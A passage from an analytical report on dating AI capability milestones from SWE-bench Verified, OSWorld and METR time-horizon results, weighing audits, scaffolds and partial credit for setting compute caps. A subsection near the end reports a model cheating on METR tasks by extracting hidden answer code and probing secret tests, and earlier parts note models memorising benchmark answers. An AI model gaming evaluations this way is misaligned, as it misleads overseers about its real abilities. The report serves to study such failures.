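Older models' scores varied even more between scaffolds. GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold that only looked up relevant files, and 28.3% with a better one called CodeR.

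GPT-4o's 33.2% with Agentless is evidence that it can repair code, but particularly weak evidence that it can act as an agent, because Agentless takes the model through a fixed procedure and does not let it decide what to do next. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) found that systems without agentic abilities could come close to the top scores. With SWE-agent, which does let the model choose its actions, GPT-4o would have missed the milestone by ten points. The first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a better claim to the milestone, because Anthropic's scaffold gave the model two tools and let it decide the order of work.

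Using the same simple scaffold for every model makes the comparison fairer and the dates later. Vals AI uses mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. SWE-bench's team announced a score of 65% with this scaffold in July 2025. On Vals AI's list, GPT-5 reaches 69.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reaches 70.0%, so the 70% crossing comes about seven months later. Claude Opus 4.5 gets 76.4% and its successor, Opus 4.6, gets 78.2%, which moves the 80% crossing from November 2025 to after February 2026. Heim and Koessler advise judging models with all their enhancements in place, which favours the earlier dates, because a cap has to work even when people look for the best scaffold.

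Extra attempts raise scores too. Some scaffolds generate several patches and submit the most promising one. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* reports 65.4% for a system in which Claude did the main work and OpenAI's o1 served as the "ensembler", so the score reflects two models with separate training runs. Some developers also report pass@3, which counts a problem as solved if any of three attempts passes the hidden tests. That figure overstates how well the system would do in practice, because a real user has no hidden tests to show which attempt to keep. Scores can also vary slightly with the company that serves the model. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* found differences of up to 1.2 points between providers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

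The effect of the token budget is harder to isolate. Anthropic says that many successful runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet took hundreds of turns and more than 100,000 tokens, so a tight limit would have turned some successes into failures. In February 2026, Epoch AI raised its token limits and rebuilt its scaffold and test environments. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page says that scores improved significantly, but because all three changed at once, it is impossible to tell how much the higher token limits contributed. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each scored higher in the scaffold that cost more per problem, which suggests that larger token budgets may help. GPT-5.5 cost $1.36 per problem in the scaffold where it did better and $0.65 in the other, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% at $1.92 and 85.8% at $0.67.

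Finally, developers have not always used all 500 problems. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 and OpenAI ran GPT-5 on 477, because the rest didn't work on their computers. Epoch AI considers the effect negligible, which is true for most purposes, but it could matter for a 70% threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 70.2% on 489 problems means it solved about 343, or 68.7% of the full 500 if the missing problems count as failures. It would have needed to solve seven of the eleven missing problems to reach 70%, and at its usual success rate it would have solved seven or eight.

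### What the audits found

OpenAI gave up on the test it had helped to build in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct patch need not have. One test looks for a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue.
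- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the issue didn't ask for. One issue describes a single fault in a sympy function, but its tests come from a fix that dealt with three.
- The remaining 5.1% had assorted other problems.

OpenAI also found that models had seen the answers. It had GPT-5 question three recent models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the issue for at least some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one, it mentioned an option that was not in the issue but was added in a later version of Django.

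The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, or 16%, compared with Brand and Denain's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. If the other 418 are sound, an agent that solved every fair problem and failed every flawed one would score about 84%. Claude Opus 5, which leads Vals AI's ranking, solved 485, so at least 67 of its successes were on flawed problems. It may have guessed unusually well what the projects' programmers wanted, but it more likely solved many of these problems from memory.

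OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that advice too in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Software agents under human supervision then confirmed problems in 200 of them, and human engineers confirmed problems in 249. Some tests were too strict, as before, but others were too lax and let incomplete work pass.

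#### Do the old dates survive?

The audits cast far more doubt on recent high scores than on the dates of the early crossings. One reason is that most of the flaws in Verified cause good patches to be rejected, so early agents were probably somewhat better than their scores. Half of the 418 sound problems is 209, or 41.8% of the full set, so the agent that held the record of 45% before October 2024 had probably already solved half of the sound problems. This correction makes the 50% crossing earlier, but probably by no more than a few months.

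Two other errors can make scores too high rather than too low. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench problems and found 169 patches on Verified that the original tests had wrongly passed. Correcting these errors changed the rank of 24.4% of the leaderboard's entries. Early models may also have memorised some answers. OpenAI warned of this when it released Verified, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. The 2026 audit tested only recent models for memorisation, so it doesn't establish how much it helped GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

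An error in the score also moves a milestone's date further when progress is slow. Between the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score rose by about four points a month. In the six months before OpenAI's audit, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, or one point a month. An error of five points would therefore move the date of an early milestone by five or six weeks, and the 80% date by five months. The dates for 33% and 50% are accurate enough for choosing a model, but the 80% date is not.

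### Would maintainers accept the patches?

A patch that passes the tests can still be bad. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and to merge it is to accept it.) Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the Verified problems. The patches came from five models, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers which patches a person had written.

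The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of them, which shows how much such judgments vary. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or failed to fix the fault.

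The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions would make a 50% milestone come much later. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models, passed the tests on 63 of the 95 problems, or 66%. Subtracting the average gap gives an adjusted acceptance rate of about 42%. By this estimate, maintainers would not have merged half of any model's work, although the last model in the study came out nearly a year after models crossed 50% on the automated tests. METR also used the results to estimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon, which was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions, but it warns that such figures require extrapolating beyond the data.

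The study is best read as a measure of what agents produced without help in 2024 and 2025, which makes it relevant to a tool-only regime. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would usually get comments and revise. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. But METR also made the review more lenient by asking the maintainers to overlook the absence of new tests, which they would normally require.

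### Which score has a reason behind it

The score on this test at which agents become useful depends on the job. Suppose a repair takes a programmer T minutes by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its patch takes r minutes. If the programmer accepts the patch with probability p and otherwise does the repair by hand, the expected time with the agent is r + (1 − p)T. This is less than T when p is greater than r/T. With nine minutes of instruction and checking, p must be above 20% for the agent to save time on a 45-minute repair, and above 90% on a ten-minute repair. The test score is too high an estimate of p, because the acceptance rate in METR's results is well below it.

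Human performance would be a more natural standard, but nobody has measured how many of the 500 problems a typical engineer would solve under the same conditions. OpenAI expected the figure to be below 100%.

A milestone could instead use only the longer problems, which are closer to the tasks that worry people who want a cap. Vals AI breaks its scores down by estimated human working time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 83% of the problems that take under 15 minutes but 31% of those that take one to four hours. GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, is the earliest model on the list to solve more than half of the longer group, with 55%. However, that group has only 42 problems, and contamination was a serious concern by then.

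The date when agents passed 50% differs between tests. SWE-bench Pro appeared in September 2025, and OpenAI says that the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Agents therefore passed 50% on Pro at least nine months after they did on Verified. Terminal-Bench is less comparable. According to Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*, it measures how well models work in real command-line environments, a broader skill than repairing faults. It came out in 2025, after agents had passed 50% on Verified, so it can't independently confirm the early dates. There is also no reason to think that 50% on Terminal-Bench would take the same skill as 50% on Verified.

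Among the scores on Verified, 50% is the easiest to defend as a milestone, though only as a convention. Above it, an agent is more likely to pass a task than to fail, and people commonly use the same success rate for time horizons. Most choices of method also change the date it was reached by only a few months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had clearly passed 50% by February 2025 with an ordinary scaffold and no correction for bad tests, and more generous choices move the date back only to the autumn of 2024. A stricter standard, that maintainers would accept half of an agent's patches, requires a later model than any METR studied.

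## Milestones set by computer-use tests

A coding agent can work entirely in text. It reads files, runs commands and gets error messages when something breaks. But most office work happens in programs built for people, with windows, menus and buttons. To use them, an AI system has to look at a picture of the screen, decide where to click or what to type, and look again to see what happened. AI developers call this computer use. Mistakes are easy to make and to miss, since a click slightly too low can change the wrong spreadsheet cell without producing an error message. The agent must spot the mistake in the next picture and undo it.

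Computer use matters to a tool-only regime because it brings generality, one of the three properties that worry Aguirre. A system that can operate any ordinary program could in principle do much of the work people do at desks.

### How OSWorld works

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the main test of computer use, has 369 tasks on a computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The tasks involve web browsing, email, documents, spreadsheets and image editing, and about a quarter need more than one program. Most evaluators leave out eight tasks that require Google Drive.

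Each task runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that evaluators can reset to the same state. In one task, the user wants every blank cell between B1 and E30 of an open spreadsheet filled with the value from the cell above. The agent receives a screenshot and replies with a command, such as a click at a given position. The virtual machine carries out the command and returns a new screenshot. The agent can copy and paste down the columns, as a person would, or write a short Python script that edits the file directly. When the agent declares the task finished, a checking script tests whether the result is correct, regardless of how the agent produced it. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different checking functions. They also included 30 impossible tasks, which the agent passes by saying that they can't be done.

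Computer science students who had not used the programs before solved 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes. The best model, GPT-4, solved 12.24% when it received a text description of everything on the screen. With screenshots alone, no model exceeded 5.8%.

### The climb past the human baseline

In July 2025 XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, released a revised version of the test. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes more than 300 fixes. Some websites had changed or begun to block automated visitors, and some checkers rejected valid solutions. XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the checkers, whereas Epoch AI found that the update affected most of the instructions too. Either way, scores from before and after the revision are not directly comparable.

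| Task set | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | April 2024 | GPT-4 with a text description | 12.2% |
| Original | October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0% |
| Original | January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator | 38.1% |
| Revised | July 2025 | Operator's model | 31.3% |
| Revised | July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| Revised | October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| Revised | October 2025 | Agent S3 with GPT-5, best of ten | 69.9% |
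| Revised | December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, best of ten | 72.6% |
| Revised | March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| Revised | April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% |
| Revised | August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The October 2024 score comes from LLM Stats' *OSWorld Extended* and the January 2025 score from Codesota's *OSWorld*. The scores on the revised set come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces results that XLANG Lab has verified. Its dates can be a month or two after a model's release.

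The revision of the test set probably explains little of Operator's apparent drop from 38.1% to 31.3%. With a 50-step limit, Operator scored 32.6% on the original set, according to Steel.dev, and 31.3% on the revised set. The step limit can change scores a great deal, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 42.9% with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100.

At least three systems could be called the first above the human baseline. AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) reported 76.26% in October 2025, but the company had trained its agent partly on OSWorld tasks, and the score is not among the verified results. Simular (2025) claimed the first crossing in December with the 72.6% in the table, which XLANG Lab did verify. Simular's system makes ten attempts at each task and picks the most promising. With a single attempt, it averaged 66.0%. This method is legitimate because the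 system chooses without seeing the checker's result, but it suits a virtual machine better than a real office, where ten attempts could send the same email ten times. The first verified system to pass the baseline with one attempt was Lenovo's HIPPO Agent, a scaffold around Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 74.5% in February 2026.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 then came within one task of the baseline without such a scaffold, and Kimi K2.6 passed it in April. The date of "human-level" computer use therefore varies by six months, depending on whether one counts unverified scores, repeated attempts and elaborate scaffolds.

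### What the human baseline is worth

A score above 72% means less than the term "human level" implies. The students were new to the software, so people who use it every day would probably do better. The students also took the original test, and XLANG Lab kept their score as the baseline for the revised one. Some of the faults the lab fixed may have lowered that score, so the same students might well have scored higher than 72% on the revised tasks.

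Epoch AI went through the tasks one by one and found that many hardly test the use of a screen:

- About 15% need only a terminal, where the user types commands. One example is closing a frozen program from the command line.
- In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts, as in the spreadsheet task.
- About 10% have serious errors. In one, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the checker also requires pick-up and return at noon. In another, the user wants to zoom out a little, and the checker accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.
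- About 10% depend on live websites, so they can become harder or impossible as the sites change.

A system that solved only the tasks in the first two groups would score about 45%, and could reach the human baseline by also solving half of the remaining tasks. Real systems' successes don't divide so neatly between the groups, but the first two verified systems to score above the baseline could both run code as well as click.

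Epoch AI also found many instructions ambiguous. One instruction is to align a textbox to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it, and Epoch's two reviewers disagreed about whether it was clear enough to be fair. Epoch gives no firm figure for how common this is, but infers from the students' score that ambiguity can spoil at most 28% of the tasks. Guessing what a user means is useful for an assistant, but it is a different skill from operating a program. The test also keeps changing, with another tenth of the instructions altered between the July 2025 revision and Epoch's review, so some of the later improvement may come from easier or fairer tasks.

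OSWorld tasks are also short. Half need six actions or fewer, and only 5% need more than 50. "Human-level" here therefore means that agents do small computer chores about as reliably as students who are learning the software. Models did poorly in 2024, so this is a real achievement, but it is a much smaller one than doing an office worker's job.

### The same agents on longer tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) tests agents on 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim, for example, the agent must read the company's instructions, find the right amounts among messy receipts, match them to bank charges and look up employee details in an old report. An email may change the task while the agent is working, and if the evidence conflicts, the agent should ask the user before submitting the claim.

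The best system in the study, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, or about 22. Each attempt cost about $72, or roughly $350 per completed task. On the older test, the same leading agents score between 79% and 83%, well above the human baseline. Success also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes.

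The agents could click and write code well enough, but they lost track of instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes. Task difficulty also differed between agents and people. Only 11% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were easy for the agents. For example, a moving pop-up window is a minor nuisance to a person, but an agent working from occasional screenshots clicks where the close button used to be.

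"Human level" is a poor name for a milestone unless it specifies the type and length of task and the kind of person. In mid-2026 the same agents were above human level on two-minute chores but failed about four-fifths of longer jobs. Two annotators had to complete each of those longer jobs before it entered the test, so people can do them, but this doesn't measure how often a typical worker would succeed.

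#### Full completion and partial credit

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, which gives credit for each part of a task that the agent gets right. It isn't comparable with the 20.6%, which counts only tasks that the agent completed in full, or with the students' 72.36%, which was on the old test.

Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have about 27 checkpoints on average. An agent that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints scores 96% under partial credit and zero under full completion. Claude Opus 4.8's partial score was 54.8%, which is the fairer number to compare with Astra's 72.6%. The two scores still aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI used an August version of the test and only the tasks that work without internet access.

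OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks Astra completed in full, but other models' results allow a rough estimate. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, runs with partial scores of 69 to 73% completed between 33 and 39% of tasks. Astra's result would probably be similar if the offline tasks are about as hard as the rest. A higher partial score doesn't always mean more completed tasks, though. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5's partial score rose from 68.9% to 73.1%, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 36.9% to 33.3%.

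Full completion is a better measure than partial credit for a milestone about autonomy, because even an expense claim with one wrong field needs a person to find and correct the error. Partial credit measures how much of a job the agent did, which is useful to someone who plans to finish it. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting has the highest rate of full completion, at 44.3%.

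### How far computer use trailed coding

AI systems reached each score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, five to ten months after they reached the same score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding. The table compares the SWE-bench Verified dates with the earliest OSWorld dates, using verified results for OSWorld's revised set.

| Score | Coding | Computer use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | August 2024 | January 2025, original set | 5 months |
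| 50% | October to December 2024 | By July 2025, revised set | 7 to 9 months |
| 70% | February 2025 | December 2025, revised set | 10 months |
| 80% | November 2025 | April 2026, revised set | 5 months |

The delay at 50% could be shorter, because the first systems above that score used o3, which OpenAI had released in April. Comparing the same model's scores on both tests avoids this uncertainty about dates. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on coding and 22% on computer use. A year later, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77% on coding (according to Anthropic) and 63% on computer use. The gap had roughly halved, from 27 points to 14.

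Equal percentages on the coding test and OSWorld don't mean equal skill, because most of the coding problems take an engineer between a few minutes and an hour, while a typical OSWorld task takes two minutes. Computer use is further behind on longer work. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex solved more than half of the coding problems that take one to four hours. Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored below 50% on OSWorld 2.0.

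A milestone reached later doesn't necessarily require more compute. An early version of o3 scored above 70% on coding, but the released model scored only 23.0% on OSWorld. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for computer use, scored 27.4%. Pairing o3 with Jedi-7B, a small model that locates where to click on the screen, raised o3's score to 51.0%. XLANG Lab attributes the success of the specialised models it examined mainly to large collections of recordings of people using computers. Computer use may have lagged behind coding largely because developers gathered the right data later.

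By April 2026, the specialised model Holo3-35B-A3B had reached 80.4%. Judging by its name, it uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual formula it would have to train on more than 50 trillion tokens to exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A cap might have to be stricter than any proposed so far to prevent that score.

A tool-only regime has more reason to base its cap on the coding milestone. The early dates for that milestone are steadier, and agents already do much of their computer use through code. Even on OSWorld 2.0, which Yuan and colleagues designed around the graphical interface, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, file operations and direct connections to software. A cap based on human-level skill with the graphical interface would allow agents that can do much of the same work with scripts.

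The best argument for basing a milestone on computer-use tests is that they cover more general work. Someone who wants to allow strong coding tools but forbid AI that can do general office work needs evidence from outside software engineering, and full completion of long computer-use tasks is closer to that evidence than any SWE-bench score. However, no published result has yet reached half of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, so that milestone can't yet be used to calibrate a compute limit.

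## Milestones set by the length of task a system can finish

Tests of coding and computer use have tasks of very different lengths, which makes their percentage scores hard to compare. METR's 50% time horizon avoids this problem by measuring the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes skilled humans. Lawmakers can picture an hour's or a day's work more easily than a percentage of Django faults fixed.

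Length is also a reasonable measure of agentic skill in particular. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) examined failed attempts by two OpenAI models. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed in 12 of its 31 failed attempts. The later o1 did this in only 2 of 32, although the tasks it failed were harder. It most often failed by giving up too early.

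### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they complete each task as quickly as they can. The original 170 tasks take from one second to 30 hours. Picking out the shell script from a list of four file names takes three seconds. Fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Making a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster takes eight hours.

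METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. If METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

The AI system then attempts the same tasks, typically eight times each, inside a scaffold. METR counts each attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a graded score, it sets the pass mark at roughly the level people reach.

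The third step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. It has a simple form when written in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds of success are 1, so the system succeeds half the time. METR finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

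Suppose an invented agent produces these results:

| Human time for the task | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 20% | 1 to 4 |

Each fourfold increase in length cuts the odds of success to a quarter, so the curve with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 fits all three rows. This curve gives horizons of one hour at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. A second agent could have the same 50% horizon but a flatter curve, with β = 0.6. It would pass 30% of the four-hour tasks, more than the first agent, but only 70% of the 15-minute ones, and its 80% horizon would be six minutes.

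The horizon measures the difficulty of a task rather than the time the AI spends on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they get right. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a system with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third and always failed about a third.

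### When systems crossed each length

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-measured 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table shows some of those measurements and two later results.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Length crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | None |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32 to 106 min | One hour, barely |
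| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | One hour, clearly |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 h | One working day |
| Claude Mythos Preview | By May 2026 | At least 16 h | Beyond the reliable range | Two working days |

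The value for Opus 4.6 comes from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and its interval comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The values for models up to Opus 4.5 predate it, which probably explains why Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 3 hours 23 minutes.

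The first system to pass 15 minutes came after GPT-4o (May 2024), which METR put at about 5 minutes on the new tasks, and no later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was probably o1 or one of the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that METR also tested from that period. But 15 minutes is a poor milestone, because a small gain in skill or a small measurement error could move a system's measured horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, while longer ones get steadily harder.

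The one-hour crossing is better established. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate is exactly one hour, and it was 56 minutes on METR's earlier tasks, so whether the model counts as crossing is a matter of rounding. But the whole interval for o3 lies above an hour, which puts the crossing no later than April 2025 unless the human times are wrong. Scaffolds matter less here than on SWE-bench. When METR moved to different evaluation software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate on the new tasks changed from 56 to 57 minutes, and o3's from 116 to 119.

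Because horizons have grown so fast, wide intervals around them add less uncertainty to dates than their width suggests. METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. At the faster rate, a horizon that is wrong by a factor of two moves the date of a crossing by about three months.

### What a higher success rate demands

A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that nobody will check. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons at 80% success, which were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes figures for GPT-5 on the older tasks that give a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon.

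A regulator who required 80% success on one-hour tasks would therefore place the milestone about a year after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-5, released in August 2025, falls well short of that standard, but Opus 4.6 meets it. No measurement shows any system completing day-long tasks 80% of the time.

#### The constant-failure-rate model

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a model of how reliability should fall with task length. In this model, an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. Its chance of completing a task of t minutes is then e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. Radioactive decay follows the same rule, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life.

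Under the model, that one number determines every other horizon. Success falls to 80% when λt = −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223, and to 50% when λt = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon for every agent (0.223 ÷ 0.693). For Opus 4.6, the predicted 80% horizon is 3 hours 51 minutes, more than three times the measured value. For GPT-5, the measured ratio is 0.18, also well below the predicted 0.32.

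Part of the discrepancy comes from how METR fits its curve. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into successes. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. After METR roughly corrected for them, four fitting methods gave ratios of 0.17 to 0.20.

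That still leaves a gap, most likely because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If some are easy for an agent and others almost impossible, it will fail some short tasks and pass some long ones, which makes the average curve flatter than the curve for any one kind of task. Consistent with this explanation, GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others. A constant failure rate doesn't describe METR's mixed collection, though it might still describe an agent's progress through one kind of work.

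Using the factor of 0.32 to convert published 50% horizons to 80% horizons would date reliable agents too early, and would probably lead to a cap that is too strict.

### Task lengths in developers' own definitions

AI developers have also used task length to define levels of ability. In its 2024 scaling policy, which sets rules for when a model needs stronger safeguards, Anthropic treated software tasks of two to eight hours as a checkpoint on the way to more dangerous autonomy. By METR's 50% horizons, o3 reached two hours in April 2025, and Opus 4.6 passed eight hours ten months later, in February 2026.

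In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. A few days is longer than any time horizon METR has reliably measured, but OpenAI's definition includes human direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published the following month or later, reports that its agents completed only 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours on their own. A researcher who corrects the agent every hour or so can get several days' work out of a system that would usually fail if left alone for a day.

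The length in OpenAI's definition is therefore not a time horizon in METR's sense, and regulators shouldn't compare the two. Under a tool-only regime, regulators would have little reason to object to an agent that needs frequent direction, however long the project.

### Why horizons beyond a day are uncertain

METR ran short of difficult tasks just as models began to complete work that takes people a full day. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. The other 26 have estimated lengths, and METR finds that one in five such estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four. No task takes longer than 30 hours. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the table gives no exact value for Mythos Preview.

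There are so few long tasks that a handful can decide the result. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few machine-learning problems on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, and METR thinks the good results are genuine. With all tasks included, METR's correction for errors in the human times lowers the horizon to between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, depending on the curve used. Several defensible analyses therefore put Opus 4.6's horizon below a working day, and a later model might have been the first to reach that length.

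Other analytical choices raise the estimated horizons. METR's human times leave out failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that accounting for those failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%, which would put Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly above one hour. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Kwa and colleagues likewise have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's horizon, since an unusually easy set of tasks would inflate all models' horizons together.

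This defence works better for forecasting, which depends mainly on the growth rate, than for setting a cap. To use a milestone for a cap, the regulator has to know which model reached it, and that depends on the level.

#### When the system cheats

The measurement can fail badly, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) evaluated the model in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its trial submissions to discover the secret tests.

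| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Left out of the data | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Counts as success | Over 270 h | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of these figures robust. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The largest figure would mean Sol could do jobs lasting well over a month, but other evidence led METR to think Sol was not far ahead of its competitors.

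The 11.3-hour figure, which counts cheating as failure, is the most useful one for setting a cap, as long as people read it as a cautious estimate. An agent that fools the tests doesn't give users working software, so these attempts shouldn't count as successes. But an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task without cheating, in which case the figure understates its ability. Anyone setting a cap to limit dangerous autonomy also has to consider that breaking into hidden files is itself a skill.

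METR has since moved away from relying on one number. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) followed in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

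### Whose hours, and what kind of work?

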